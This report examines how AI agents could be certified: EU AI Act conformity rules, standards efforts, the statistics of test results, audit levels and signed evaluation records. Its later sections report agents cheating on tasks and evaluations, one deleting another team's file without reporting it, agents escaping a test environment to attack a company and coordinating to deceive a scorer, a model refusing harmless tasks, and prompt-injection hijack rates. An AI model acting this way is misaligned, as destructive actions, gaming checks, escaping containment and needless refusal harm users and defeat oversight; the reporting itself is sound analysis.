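If all three checks succeed, the company signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE mark and registers the agent.

In ISO's terms, this is a first-party declaration. Making a false one is riskier than making a false advertising claim, because authorities can demand the documentation and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for most breaches. How well this deters false declarations depends on how often authorities check.

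For some systems, an outside assessor has to be involved. The Act calls it a notified body, meaning a testing or certification organisation that a national authority has approved for the job. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 43*, an annotated copy of the amended rules, gives the division:

| System | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Biometric systems | The provider, if it has fully applied the official standards; otherwise a notified body |
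| Systems in the other seven listed areas | The provider |
| Medical devices and other products under the listed laws | Whoever the product's own law requires, often a notified body |

The recruitment company therefore never needs an outsider to test its agent, no matter how many people apply for jobs through it. AIUC-1 is stricter on this point, but it is voluntary.

### What the mark tells a customer

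An employer that buys the agent can tell whether a notified body took part, because that body's four-digit number would appear beside the mark. The employer also gets instructions that must state how accurate the agent is and describe known risks. But the technical documentation is for authorities and notified bodies, so neither the employer nor a rejected applicant has a right to read the test reports.

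The CE mark may also concern a law other than the AI Act. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Panai, Feliciano and colleagues, 2026) points out that providers of agents face several EU laws, including data-protection law and the Cyber Resilience Act. From December 11, 2027, the Cyber Resilience Act will require a CE mark on most software sold as a product. If the valve supplier bought its sales agent as packaged software, it could carry a CE mark that concerned only cybersecurity. The declaration of conformity lists the laws that the mark covers, so a customer should ask for it.

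### Harmonised standards and the delay

The Act's requirements are broad. For example, it requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but sets no figure for an agent that ranks job applicants. Harmonised standards should fill in such details. The Commission asks the European standards bodies to write them and publishes references to them in the EU's Official Journal. *Frequently Asked Questions*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, explains that a high-risk system that follows these standards is presumed to comply with the parts of the Act they cover.

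The standards are voluntary, but this presumption makes them powerful. If the recruitment company follows them, it does not have to defend its own reading of "appropriate", and an authority that disagreed would have to explain why following the standard was not enough. A certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI, does not give this protection.

A joint committee of two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, is writing most of the standards. The Commission's original request listed ten subjects, including risk management, human oversight and cybersecurity, but none specific to agents. The committee missed its original deadline of April 2025. Its draft on quality management systems, prEN 18286, went out for public comment in October 2025.

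The people who write these standards also have much more influence than their position suggests. On November 27, 2026, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called for more openness about how the standards are developed. The request is reasonable because companies send experts to the committees, and a weak standard would make compliance cheaper for those companies.

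### The dates after the 2026 amendments

The late standards are a main reason why the EU postponed the high-risk rules. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, also blames delays in setting up national authorities. The main dates for agents are now:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| August 2, 2026 | Providers must make sure people know they are dealing with an AI |
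| December 2, 2026 | Generative systems already on sale before August must mark their output as artificial |
| December 2, 2027 | High-risk rules for the listed areas, such as employment (previously August 2, 2026) |
| August 2, 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products (previously August 2, 2027) |
| August 2, 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

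The high-risk rules don't apply to a system that is already on the market when they take effect, unless its provider later makes significant changes to its design or it is intended for public authorities. If the recruitment company launched its agent in November 2027, it could keep selling that design without a conformity assessment. This gives companies a reason to launch early and then avoid changing the design, which is a poor incentive for software that faces new attacks.

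The duty to disclose that an agent is an AI already applies, and it could fill the gap in disclosure that the AI Agent Index found for most agents. However, AAIF's *The EU AI Act and the New Rules for Building AI Agents* notes that the duty does not cover an agent that talks only to another machine, so it would not help if the valve buyer also used an agent.

### Who has to supply the missing information

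The amendments could also help with the problem that no single company knows the whole agent. Suppose the valve supplier adapts its general-purpose sales platform to rank job applicants. This change of purpose makes the supplier the provider of a high-risk system, so it has to do the conformity assessment even though it knows little about how the platform works.

The European Union's new text then requires the platform's maker to hand over enough technical documentation, explain known limitations and ways the system can fail, and give the supplier access for testing. The amendments also add fines for failing to cooperate. However, the maker has no such duty if it clearly stated that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. A cautious maker could put that statement in every contract, and the supplier would then have to find another platform or a different use.

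The Commission's AI Office now supervises most systems whose provider also made the underlying model. ChatGPT Agent fits that description. National authorities will generally supervise agents that combine one company's model with another company's software.

Agents also appear by name in a new list of codes that notified bodies use to state which kinds of AI they can assess. Code AIH 0401 covers emerging technologies "not covered by other codes, including Agentic AI". An agent built on a language model might also fit under the code for generative AI, so the boundary between the two codes may need clarifying. Both codes describe the assessor's competence and do not set a test for the agent.

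### The American standards initiative

The United States has no comparable requirement for agents in general. On February 17, 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, launched a programme to encourage voluntary standards. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* describes three areas of work: industry-led standards, open protocols that let agents work together, and research on agent security and identity.

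The first outputs were mostly requests for input. NIST asked for information about agent security by March 9 and for comments on a paper about identity and authorisation by April 2. It also planned meetings from April onwards about what prevents particular industries from adopting AI. In the announcement, NIST promised further research and guidelines but did not mention a certificate.

The security evaluations could be the most useful part for a buyer. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) lists "consumer comparison" as one of their purposes. If NIST ran the same attacks on several sales platforms and published the results, the valve supplier could choose a safer one. The buyer would still need evidence about the supplier's own tools and settings.

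NIST's voluntary documents can gain legal weight when states refer to them. Texas's AI law, for example, gives companies a defence if they discover a violation through an internal review and substantially follow NIST's guidance on generative AI risks. An agent standard could gain legal weight in the same way, even if NIST never certified anyone.

### Licensed verifiers and protection from lawsuits

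The original version of California's Senate Bill 813, introduced in 2025 by State Senator Jerry McNerney, would have had the state's attorney general license private bodies to certify AI models and applications. Developers could have used a certificate as a defence in lawsuits over injury or property damage. The bill stalled in committee that year.

Supporters of such laws want to encourage testing without making developers wait for government approval. Private verifiers could update their tests faster than a legislature could amend a law, and the state could withdraw a careless verifier's licence. Developers would also know in advance what a court is likely to accept as reasonable care. Ohio has had a similar law for data breaches since 2018, which gives companies that follow a recognised security framework, such as the ISO 27000 family, a defence against certain lawsuits.

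Legal protection makes a certificate valuable to a developer even if the testing does little good. Suppose an agent that controls warehouse machinery has a 2% chance each year of causing a $5 million injury, so the developer's expected liability is $100,000 a year. A certificate costs $60,000 a year, and the testing reduces the risk only to 1.8%, which prevents $10,000 of expected harm. The developer would not buy the certificate for that reduction alone. But if the certificate fully protected it from liability, the developer would save $40,000 a year by buying it, and injured workers would bear an expected loss of $90,000 a year.

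Verifiers would also have the same reason to be lenient as AIUC-1's auditors. A licence could limit this if the state compared the accident records of certified agents and acted on the results.

A weaker form of protection would reduce both problems. The certificate could create a presumption that the developer took reasonable care, which an injured person could overturn with evidence. The protection could also cover only the uses and risks that the verifier tested. If the verifier tested whether the warehouse agent stopped for people but not whether it resisted hidden instructions, the developer would have no special protection after an attack that used hidden instructions.

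### Britain's plan to certify the testers

The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* in September 2025. The roadmap counted 524 companies in the country's AI assurance market, of which independent assurance firms made up a relatively small part. The market contributed about £1 billion to the economy in 2024, and the government expected that figure to exceed £18.8 billion by 2035 if it could remove barriers to AI adoption. Such an increase would require growth of about 30% a year.

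The roadmap compared three ways the government could improve the quality of these firms' work: supporting certification or registration of individual assessors, certification of the methods they use, or accreditation of whole firms. The government preferred to start with the assessors, because standards for AI testing were too immature for the other two. It planned to bring together a group to write a voluntary code of ethics and a list of the skills an assessor needs, and to work on what information assessors should get from the companies they examine. It also announced an £11 million fund for new assurance methods.

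Starting with people makes sense when nobody agrees on the tests, because a skilled assessor can at least notice a poor test. But as with accreditation, the valve buyer would benefit only indirectly.

The plan's future is less clear than it was in 2025. The government's website now labels the roadmap as a publication of the 2024 to 2026 Starmer government. The label doesn't show that the policy has been withdrawn or that the present government is committed to it. A new commitment, or money already paid out by the fund, would be useful evidence for an assurance firm deciding whether to train staff for the new profession.

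### The ITU, Singapore and ISO

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technology, started work on agents on July 9, 2026. Constantin (2026), in *UN's digital agency launches an initiative to make AI agents trustworthy*, reports that it is setting up a focus group, which brings experts together before formal standards are written. The group will develop frameworks for agents that people can recognise, trust to act within limits, and hold answerable to the people they act for. ITU standards are voluntary unless a country writes them into law, so any effect on the valve trade is probably years away.

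In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. It advises organisations to limit an agent's tools and access before deployment, make named people responsible for it, and test whether it completes tasks, follows policies and uses tools correctly. Organisations that follow the framework don't receive a certificate, but buyers could base questions to suppliers on its advice. The valve buyer, for example, might ask who at the supplier can approve a change to the agent's order limit.

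In 2022, ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published an AI vocabulary, ISO/IEC 22989, that defines an AI agent as an automated entity that senses its environment, responds to it and acts to achieve its goals. This definition is broad enough to include simple control systems, so it would be a poor basis for deciding which products need a certificate. A newer series, ISO/IEC 42119, covers methods for testing AI. These could make a certifier's tests more consistent, but the certifier would still have to choose the attacks and the pass mark for each kind of agent.

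| Body | Instrument | Binding? | Covers agent behaviour? | Yields a certificate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | AI Act's high-risk rules | Yes, from December 2027 | Yes, for high-risk uses | CE mark, usually self-awarded |
| CEN and CENELEC | Draft harmonised standards | No, but they give a presumption of compliance | Partly; not specific to agents | No |
| NIST | AI Agent Standards Initiative | No | Yes, through security evaluations | No |
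| California | Senate Bill 813 | Stalled; certification would be voluntary | Left to licensed verifiers | It would |
| United Kingdom | Third-party assurance roadmap | No | No, it concerns assessors | Possibly, for assessors |
| ITU | Focus group on agents | No | Planned | No |
| Singapore | Framework for agentic AI | No | Yes, as advice | No |
| ISO and IEC | ISO/IEC 42119 series | No | Testing methods only | No |

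## How much does a passed test prove about an agent?

A passed test puts a limit on how often an agent is likely to fail, but only in situations like those in the test. If an agent completes 3,000 independent trials without a failure, its true failure rate is probably below 0.1%. An agent that takes 10,000 actions a day could still average up to ten failures daily.

### What a clean result rules out

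If an agent fails each trial independently with probability *p*, its chance of passing all *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. An agent with a higher failure rate would fail at least once in more than 95% of such tests. A tester who sees no failures can therefore treat 3/*n* as a 95% upper limit on the failure rate.

| Trials without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures a day at that limit, out of 10,000 actions |
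|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | 1,400 |
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

Two agents with AIUC-1 certificates could belong in different rows of this table.

An agent with a clean result may fail far less often than the limit, which is an upper bound rather than an estimate. The limit is also less alarming for one customer than for the company running the agent. If the valve supplier's agent gets at most 0.1% of orders wrong, a buyer who places 100 orders in a year has at most a 10% chance of seeing any error in that time.

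A clean result proves less if the developer can try again. An agent that fails 0.1% of the time has a 5% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure. If the developer runs the test five times and publishes only the best result, the chance that the published result is clean rises to 23%. This is one reason a customer would want the results of both of Cursor's test rounds.

The agent may also fail more often on some kinds of task than the overall limit suggests. If only 30 of the 3,000 trials involve a cancelled order, the limit on the failure rate for cancellations is looser, at about 10%.

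### Similar trials count for less

Testers often write a few scenarios and then vary the wording. Suppose the 3,000 trials consist of 100 scenarios with 30 versions each. An agent that handles one version of a scenario correctly will probably handle the other 29 too, so those 29 add less evidence than 29 new scenarios would.

The correction that the insurer in the claims-handling trial needed for claims from the same storm also works here. With *m* versions of each scenario and a correlation *r* between their results, the tester divides the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*. With 30 versions and an assumed correlation of 0.5, the divisor is 1 + 29 × 0.5 = 15.5. The 3,000 trials then count as about 194, and the upper limit rises from 0.1% to about 1.5%. The buyer's chance of at least one wrong order in 100 could be as high as 78%.

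### Attackers can keep trying

An attacker can hijack an agent that rarely fails by trying many times, since sending 1,000 messages costs very little. If each attempt has an independent 0.1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰).

Real attempts are rarely independent. They may all fail for the same reason, which helps the supplier, or the attacker may learn from each failure. The supplier can also limit the number of attempts. If its software blocks an account after ten suspicious messages, the same attacker has only a 1% chance per account, but may open more accounts.

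### Getting it right once and getting it right every time

All these limits assume that the test resembles the agent's real work, a quality researchers call validity. A test that gives each task only once can mislead, because a customer needs the agent to succeed every time.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured this difference on tasks most people find easy, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The benchmark has 544 tasks in 136 groups of four close variants. Each of 18 models tried every task six times.

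The five best models got 96% to 98% of the answers right on a single try. The researchers then used the six tries to calculate how often a model would solve all four tasks in a group on four tries each, which takes 16 correct answers. The same five models averaged 85.8% on this stricter measure. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 percentage points on single tries and by 29.4 points on the stricter measure, partly because Claude refused some harmless tasks.

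These results suggest that a tester with a limited number of trials should divide them between new tasks and repeats according to how consistent the model is. GPT-6.2 Astra answered correctly on 97.8% of single tries. If its errors had been random, it would have got the same task right four times out of four about 91.5% of the time. It actually did so 97.5% of the time, because it mostly failed the same few tasks. A tester learns much more about a model like this from a new task than from a repeat. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite was more erratic. It solved 83.6% of tasks at least once in four tries but only 52.6% on all four, so a tester who tried each task once would have missed many of its weaknesses.

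For the 12 best models, the correlation between close variants was only 0.09 to 0.20, below the 0.5 assumed above. The 100 scenarios with 30 versions each would then count as roughly 440 to 830 trials, for an upper limit between 0.4% and 0.7%. A small change in a task can still expose a new failure. In one group of spatial puzzles, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, while few failed the other three. The correlation could be higher for the valve supplier's agent, because one wrong entry in its stock database would make every answer that depended on it wrong.

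Kelly and colleagues kept only tasks that had already made at least one model fail, so ordinary questions should produce fewer errors. People working alone and without tools got 90.8% of the answers right on the 136 original tasks. The models also had no tools and gave only one answer per try, whereas an agent may need 20 correct steps to finish a job. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, the agent will complete all 20 without an error only 82% of the time, although it may notice and fix some errors.

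### Cheating on ordinary tasks

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched on December 1, 2026, includes a test closer to an agent's daily work. It measures how often agents built on 20 models cheat to complete ordinary tasks, a behaviour known as reward hacking. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

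The scores below come from Gray Swan and Faisal. Each score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios.

| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

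The largest differences are too big to be due to chance, but chance could explain the small ones. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so a buyer shouldn't put much weight on its lead over Gemini 4 Neon.

The ranking changes for prompt injection. According to 东方财富网's *AI 作弊率测试出炉* (2026), a Chinese news report on the tracker, Gemini 4 Argon had one of the best results, a 2.3% chance of being hijacked across 15 different attacks. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL had the worst, at 94.3%. If these figures mean at least one success in 15 independent attempts, the average success rate per attempt was about 0.16% for Gemini and 17% for Nemotron. Even at Gemini's rate, an attacker who made 1,000 attempts would have about a 79% chance of succeeding at least once.

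The tracker would help the valve supplier choose a model, but it doesn't test the supplier's own tools and instructions. Gray Swan keeps its test tasks private so that developers cannot train their models on them. It pays for the public tests itself, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers, which gives it a commercial reason to stay on good terms with the companies it ranks.

An agent's behaviour can also depend on the other agents around it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do so, and 94% cheated if the teammate's cheat had been accepted. The effect carried over to a different problem with no record of anyone else's work, where 70% of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated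 again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A supplier that tests its sales agent alone and then connects it to a team of agents should therefore test the whole team. A model may also behave differently when it can tell that it is being tested.

Agents sometimes cheat on tests. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports cheating in every one of the institute's capability evaluations. An agent that finds the answer key may seem to have solved a hard problem. Faisal describes an extreme case from July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke out of their closed-off environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin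 board as they looked for ways to deceive the automatic scorer. A high score from such a run would be poor evidence of skill, but a tester who read the messages would learn a lot about the agents' safety.

### The decline of SWE-bench Verified

Even a carefully built test can lose its value within two years. SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI released in August 2024, became a standard measure of how well AI can program. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, each of its 500 tasks is based on a real problem report from one of 12 open-source Python projects. A model has to change the code so that it passes automatic checks. People had reviewed the tasks to remove faulty ones, and AI companies regularly reported their scores when they launched new models.

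OpenAI stopped using the SWE-bench Verified benchmark in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the benchmark was increasingly contaminated, meaning that models had seen the tasks or their solutions in training. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or to the benchmark.

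OpenAI examined the tasks in SWE-bench Verified that models often failed, which made up 27.6% of the benchmark. *为何 SWE-bench Verified 已无法衡量前沿编程能力* (2026), the Chinese version of its announcement, reports that at least 59.4% of these tasks had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, or 16%, so a programmer who solved everything correctly could have scored as little as 84%, not far above the best model.

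Faulty checks lower a good model's score, while contamination raises a model's score above what it would get on new work. These errors don't necessarily cancel out, because a model that has memorised a published solution can pass a faulty check that rejects a correct new solution. A higher score might then show only that a model had seen more of the answers.

An agent can also find the answer during the test by getting information it would not have in the real situation the test imitates. NIST calls this "solution contamination" and includes SWE-bench Verified among its examples. New tasks do not solve this problem if the agent can still look up the solution while it works.

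OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but in July 2026 its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) argues that nobody should publish a ranking without an audit trail. The trail would include the results of any audit, the hidden requirements behind the checks, tests for leaked answers, and a second score on a cleaner set of tasks.

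Ganhotra's rule would also suit certificates for agents, but it conflicts with keeping the tasks private, because outsiders cannot check private tasks for faults. Kelly and colleagues compromise by publishing only 112 of their 544 tasks.

### Four levels of assurance

A reader also needs to know whether the test took place as described and whether the company left anything out. *Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and colleagues, proposes four AI Assurance Levels for audits of companies that build the most capable AI systems. At higher levels, auditors get more access and rely less on the company's word. The paper also estimates costs and readiness dates, but the costs are very uncertain, and the dates are forecasts from January 2026 that depend on investment.

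| Level | Duration | Access | Estimated cost | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Requests to several versions of a system, with safety filters on or off, and some internal information | $300,000–$600,000 | Possible already |
| 2, moderate | At least several months | Partial access to the workings of key systems, plus training records, safety documents and staff interviews | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
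| 3, high | Several years | Full access to all models, and authority to examine any part of the company | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| 4, very high | Continuous | All of this, plus tamper-evident records, hardware checks and surprise inspections | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

At level 1, auditors accept most of what the company tells them. People in some other fields would not call this an audit, but Brundage and colleagues consider it better evidence than a company's self-assessment. At level 4, auditors assume the company may be trying hard to deceive them.

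| Level | What auditors can detect | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dangerous abilities that show up in standard tests, and obvious gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that take skill to bring out, practices that differ from the documents, and any deliberate concealment |
| 2 | Careless safety work, and favourable results picked from a larger set | Problems in areas they did not sample, and long-running concealment |
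| 3 | Most concealment, including large training runs that the company did not disclose | Highly sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring system |
| 4 | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways to evade the checks |

If a developer ran the 3,000-trial test five times and published only the best result, a level 1 auditor could easily miss it. A level 2 auditor can study the testing records, repeat some of the developer's tests, and check that the tested model is the one customers use.

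However, a higher level only gives a reader more reason to believe that the agent completed 3,000 trials without a failure. Those trials are still consistent with a failure rate of up to 0.1%.

Auditors might also examine the wrong system. Brundage and colleagues warn of "portfolio blindness", in which auditors study a company's best-known or best-behaved product and overlook a riskier one. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to look at the whole company. They recommend level 1 as a minimum for leading AI systems and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

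The valve supplier could not afford any of this for one sales agent. Even the cheapest level 1 audit would cost six times the value of a $50,000 order. A model maker can spread the cost over its customers. A $600,000 audit shared by 10,000 businesses costs each of them $60, but each would still have to test its own agent.

### Can a limited claim support a certificate?

A sceptic could conclude that nobody should certify agents yet. A laboratory can list most of the ways people will use a kettle, but nobody can list all the messages an agent will receive. Without a defined population of messages to sample from, a failure rate of 0.1% has no clear meaning. Attackers will look for whatever the testers left out, and developers may tune the agent to the test. Later changes to the agent can make the result out of date. Buyers may ignore these limits and assume that a certified agent is safe.

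A certificate can be limited to a smaller claim. In an example from Brundage and colleagues, a level 1 auditor would conclude only that three weeks of testing had found no evidence that a system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. The valve supplier's certificate could state that one version of its agent, connected to its stock database, answered 3,000 enquiries chosen at random from last year's and invented no delivery dates. That claim has a clear population, last year's enquiries, so a buyer can judge whether its own enquiry is similar.

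The reply is convincing for ordinary mistakes. If an invented delivery date costs a buyer $500 on average, a failure rate of at most 0.1% means an expected loss of at most 50 cents per enquiry. The buyer can compare that with the value of the time the agent saves, or with the expected loss from a human salesperson's mistakes.

A passed test is weak evidence about rare disasters and determined attackers. Showing that a disaster happens in fewer than one in a million actions would take about three million independent trials without a failure, and even that result wouldn't cover an attacker, who doesn't choose actions at random. A certificate could still include how much effort an attack took, for example that four specialists spent 40 hours attacking the agent and succeeded twice. That would help a buyer compare two agents, but it wouldn't give the probability that the next attacker will succeed.

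For those risks, the supplier can gain more from limiting the damage than from running a longer test. Software outside the agent could block any order over $50,000 and any order that would take the day's total above $200,000. As long as the attacker could not change those limits, a hijacked agent could not commit the supplier to more than $200,000 a day. A tester could check the limits by trying to exceed them, without predicting everything the agent might do.

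## What should an evaluation record contain, and how can it be checked?

An evaluation record should identify the exact agent tested and give the test's method, result and limits, so that buyers can tell whether the result applies to their task. A digital signature can show who issued the record and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the test was any good or that the buyer is dealing with the same agent that was tested.

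Suppose the insurer from the claims-handling trial offers its agent to a smaller insurer, which would pay a fee for each claim the agent settles. The smaller insurer took no part in the trial, so it has to rely on the record.

### The fields and the mistakes they prevent

| Field | What it gives | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The model version, plus codes that identify the instructions and tool list | Crediting an agent with the result of an earlier or simpler version |
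| Operator | The company that runs the agent | Relying on a test of the same software in another company's hands |
| Standard | Its name and version | Treating a pass under old, easier rules as a pass under current ones |
| Tester | Who ran the test, and any accreditation for that kind of test | Taking a developer's own test for an independent one |
| Funding | Who paid the tester | Overlooking a reason to be lenient |
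| Access | What the tester could see and do | Assuming that the tester would have noticed hidden results |
| Conditions | The cases used, how the tester chose them, and which safeguards were on | Applying a result from routine cases to unusual ones |
| Result | Counts, sample size and uncertainty | Giving 20 clean trials the same weight as 3,000 |
| Exclusions | What the test left out | Assuming that the agent passed a test nobody ran |
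| Test date | When the testing took place | Mistaking the date of the signature for the date of the evidence |
| Expiry | When the issuer stops vouching for the result | Relying on old evidence |
| Report | A link to the full report, and a code that identifies the file | Reading a version that someone has since edited |
| Signature | The issuer's digital signature | Accepting a forged or altered record |

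The subject field needs the most care. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* argues that an agent's identity should link its operator, service address, model or software version, permitted tasks and evidence of past behaviour, rather than consist only of a name or wallet address. A product name such as "HomeClaims 3.1" is a poor identifier because the insurer could add a tool to the agent without changing the name.

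The identifying codes in the table are hashes, which are short codes that a standard formula computes from a file. Changing a single character of the file gives a completely different hash. If the tester records a hash of the agent's tool list, anyone who later gets the list can recompute the hash and compare the two.

The tester and the buyer have to prepare the file in the same way, because listing the same tools in a different order would change the hash. Zhou (2026), in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, therefore converts the list to a standard form first. Zhou's design for an agent certificate covers the model and its tools but has no separate field for the operator's standing instructions. The claims agent needs one, because adding a single sentence to its instructions could lead it to pay small claims without a receipt.

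The funding and access fields let a reader take into account the pressures on hired testers. For example, if the insurer chose which claims to send, the laboratory could not have known whether the insurer had left out the difficult ones.

The test date and the signature date can be months apart, as they were in QuesTek's SOC 2 report, so the record needs both.

### A record for the claims agent

The record below is invented, but it uses the design and sample size of the trial described earlier. The hashes are shortened.

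```json
{
  "subject": {
    "agent": "HomeClaims 3.1",
    "model": "ExampleModel 5.2",
    "instructionsHash": "8c1f...e07a",
    "toolListHash": "41d9...b3c6"
  },
  "operator": "Example Insurance",
  "standard": "Claims Agent Trial Protocol, version 2.0",
  "tester": "Example Testing Laboratory",
  "accreditation": "None for tests of AI agents",
  "paidBy": "Example Insurance",
  "access": "Live agent, logs and all claim files; not the model's internals",
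  "conditions": {
    "task": "Settle home-insurance claims of up to $5,000",
    "method": "Random assignment to agent or staff; blind grading",
    "safeguards": "Payments above $5,000 blocked"
  },
  "result": {
    "measure": "Claims with a serious error",
    "agent": "130 of 2,500 (5.2%)",
    "staff": "125 of 2,500 (5.0%)",
    "difference": "+0.2 points (95% interval: -1.0 to +1.4)",
    "passMark": "Upper end of interval below +2 points",
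    "verdict": "Pass"
  },
  "exclusions": ["Storm damage", "Deliberate fraud", "Prompt injection"],
  "tested": "2026-07-06 to 2026-09-13",
  "issued": "2026-10-12",
  "expires": "2027-04-12",
  "report": {"link": "(address of full report)", "hash": "f20b...91d4"},
  "status": {"list": 7, "position": 48213},
  "signature": "(signed by Example Testing Laboratory)"
}
```

The agent passed because even the upper end of the interval, 1.4 percentage points worse than staff, is below the two-point limit. But the trial does not rule out a serious-error rate more than a quarter higher than the staff's. If the record gave only the two error rates, readers might conclude that the agent is almost exactly as good as the staff.

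The exclusions are the cases that would have needed a larger sample or a separate test. Each record covers one test, so if specialists later test the agent by attacking it, their result should go in a second record with its own tester, date and method.

### How a Verifiable Credential works

The laboratory could issue the record as a Verifiable Credential, a standard format for signed statements from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets many of the web's technical standards. The format involves an issuer, a holder and a verifier. Here the issuer is the laboratory, the holder is the claims agent, and the verifier is the smaller insurer. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDID*, apply the format to AI agents. With the claims agent, their procedure would go roughly like this:

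1. The agent's operator creates a permanent identifier for it, along with a private key and a matching public key. Only the holder of the private key can produce the agent's signature, but anyone can check it with the public key.
2. The laboratory tests the agent, writes the record about that identifier, and signs it with the laboratory's own private key.
3. The agent stores the signed record. When the smaller insurer asks for evidence, it also sends a random number that it has never used before.
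4. The agent returns the record and the random number together, signed with its own key.
5. The smaller insurer looks up both public keys and checks both signatures.

The random number prevents an impostor from using a copy of the claims agent's record. The impostor could send the copy to the insurer, but it couldn't sign the new number without the agent's private key. It couldn't reuse an old reply from the agent either, because that would contain an old number.

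The laboratory may also have to revoke a record before it expires, for example if it discovers a mistake in the grading. It can't delete the copies that other people hold, so it publishes a status list, a long row of ones and zeros with a position for each record. The claims agent's record is at position 48,213. A one there means that the laboratory has revoked the record, and a zero means that it hasn't.

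The smaller insurer downloads the whole list, so the laboratory does not learn which record the insurer is checking. W3C's standard calls for at least 131,072 positions, which take up only 16 kilobytes before compression. But if the insurer's software downloads a new list once a day, it could accept a record for almost a day after it is revoked.

An issuer can also sign credentials that expire quickly and stop renewing them when something goes wrong. *Beyond DNS* (Raskar, Chari et al., 2025) proposes credentials that last less than five minutes. Such short lifetimes would suit permission to make payments better than the result of a ten-week trial, which the laboratory would have to sign again every few minutes.

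These checks don't show that the result is true. A laboratory that graded the claims carelessly can still produce a valid signature, and so can a fake laboratory invented by a dishonest insurer. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) describes the same limit in tools that fetch data for a program. Such a tool can confirm that a weather report came from a particular website, but not that the report is accurate.

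### The smaller insurer's check

The smaller insurer should make five checks, starting with the ones its software can do almost instantly. It checks the signatures first, because an altered record can't be relied on. In Zhou's simplest design, verification takes about a tenth of a millisecond.

Next, it looks for the laboratory on its own list of trusted issuers. The list should specify what each issuer is trusted to test, since a firm that is good at finding security flaws may know nothing about insurance. Raskar and colleagues would also let a verifier require at least two independent audits. The claims agent has been tested only once, by a laboratory with no relevant accreditation, so someone at the smaller insurer would have to read the full report before adding the laboratory to the list.

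The scope check needs human judgement too. Suppose the smaller insurer also wants help with claims up to $5,000, but 30% of its claims follow storms. The trial provides no evidence about storm claims. The insurer could use the agent for burst pipes and broken windows and send the storm claims to its staff.

The expiry date and the status list are easy to check, but the insurer has to decide what its software should do if it can't reach the list. Refusing every claim would cause delays, while proceeding without the list would give an attacker a reason to block it. For small claims, the insurer might accept a copy of the list that is a few hours old.

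Finally, the insurer has to establish that the agent it would be using is the agent that passed.

### Is this the agent that passed?

Under Zhou's rule, the agent can access a service only if a fresh hash of its tools matches the one on its certificate. If someone gives the claims agent a new tool for sending emails, the hashes differ and the service refuses it. This catches a mistake or a change the operator didn't notice, but a dishonest operator could hash the approved tool list while running the agent with a different one.

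Even an honest comparison can miss changes. If a tool's code is secret, Zhou can hash only its public description, which includes its name, version and accepted inputs. The company behind a payment tool could rewrite the code without changing any of these. The insurer also can't hash a model that runs on another company's servers, so the record gives only the model's name and version.

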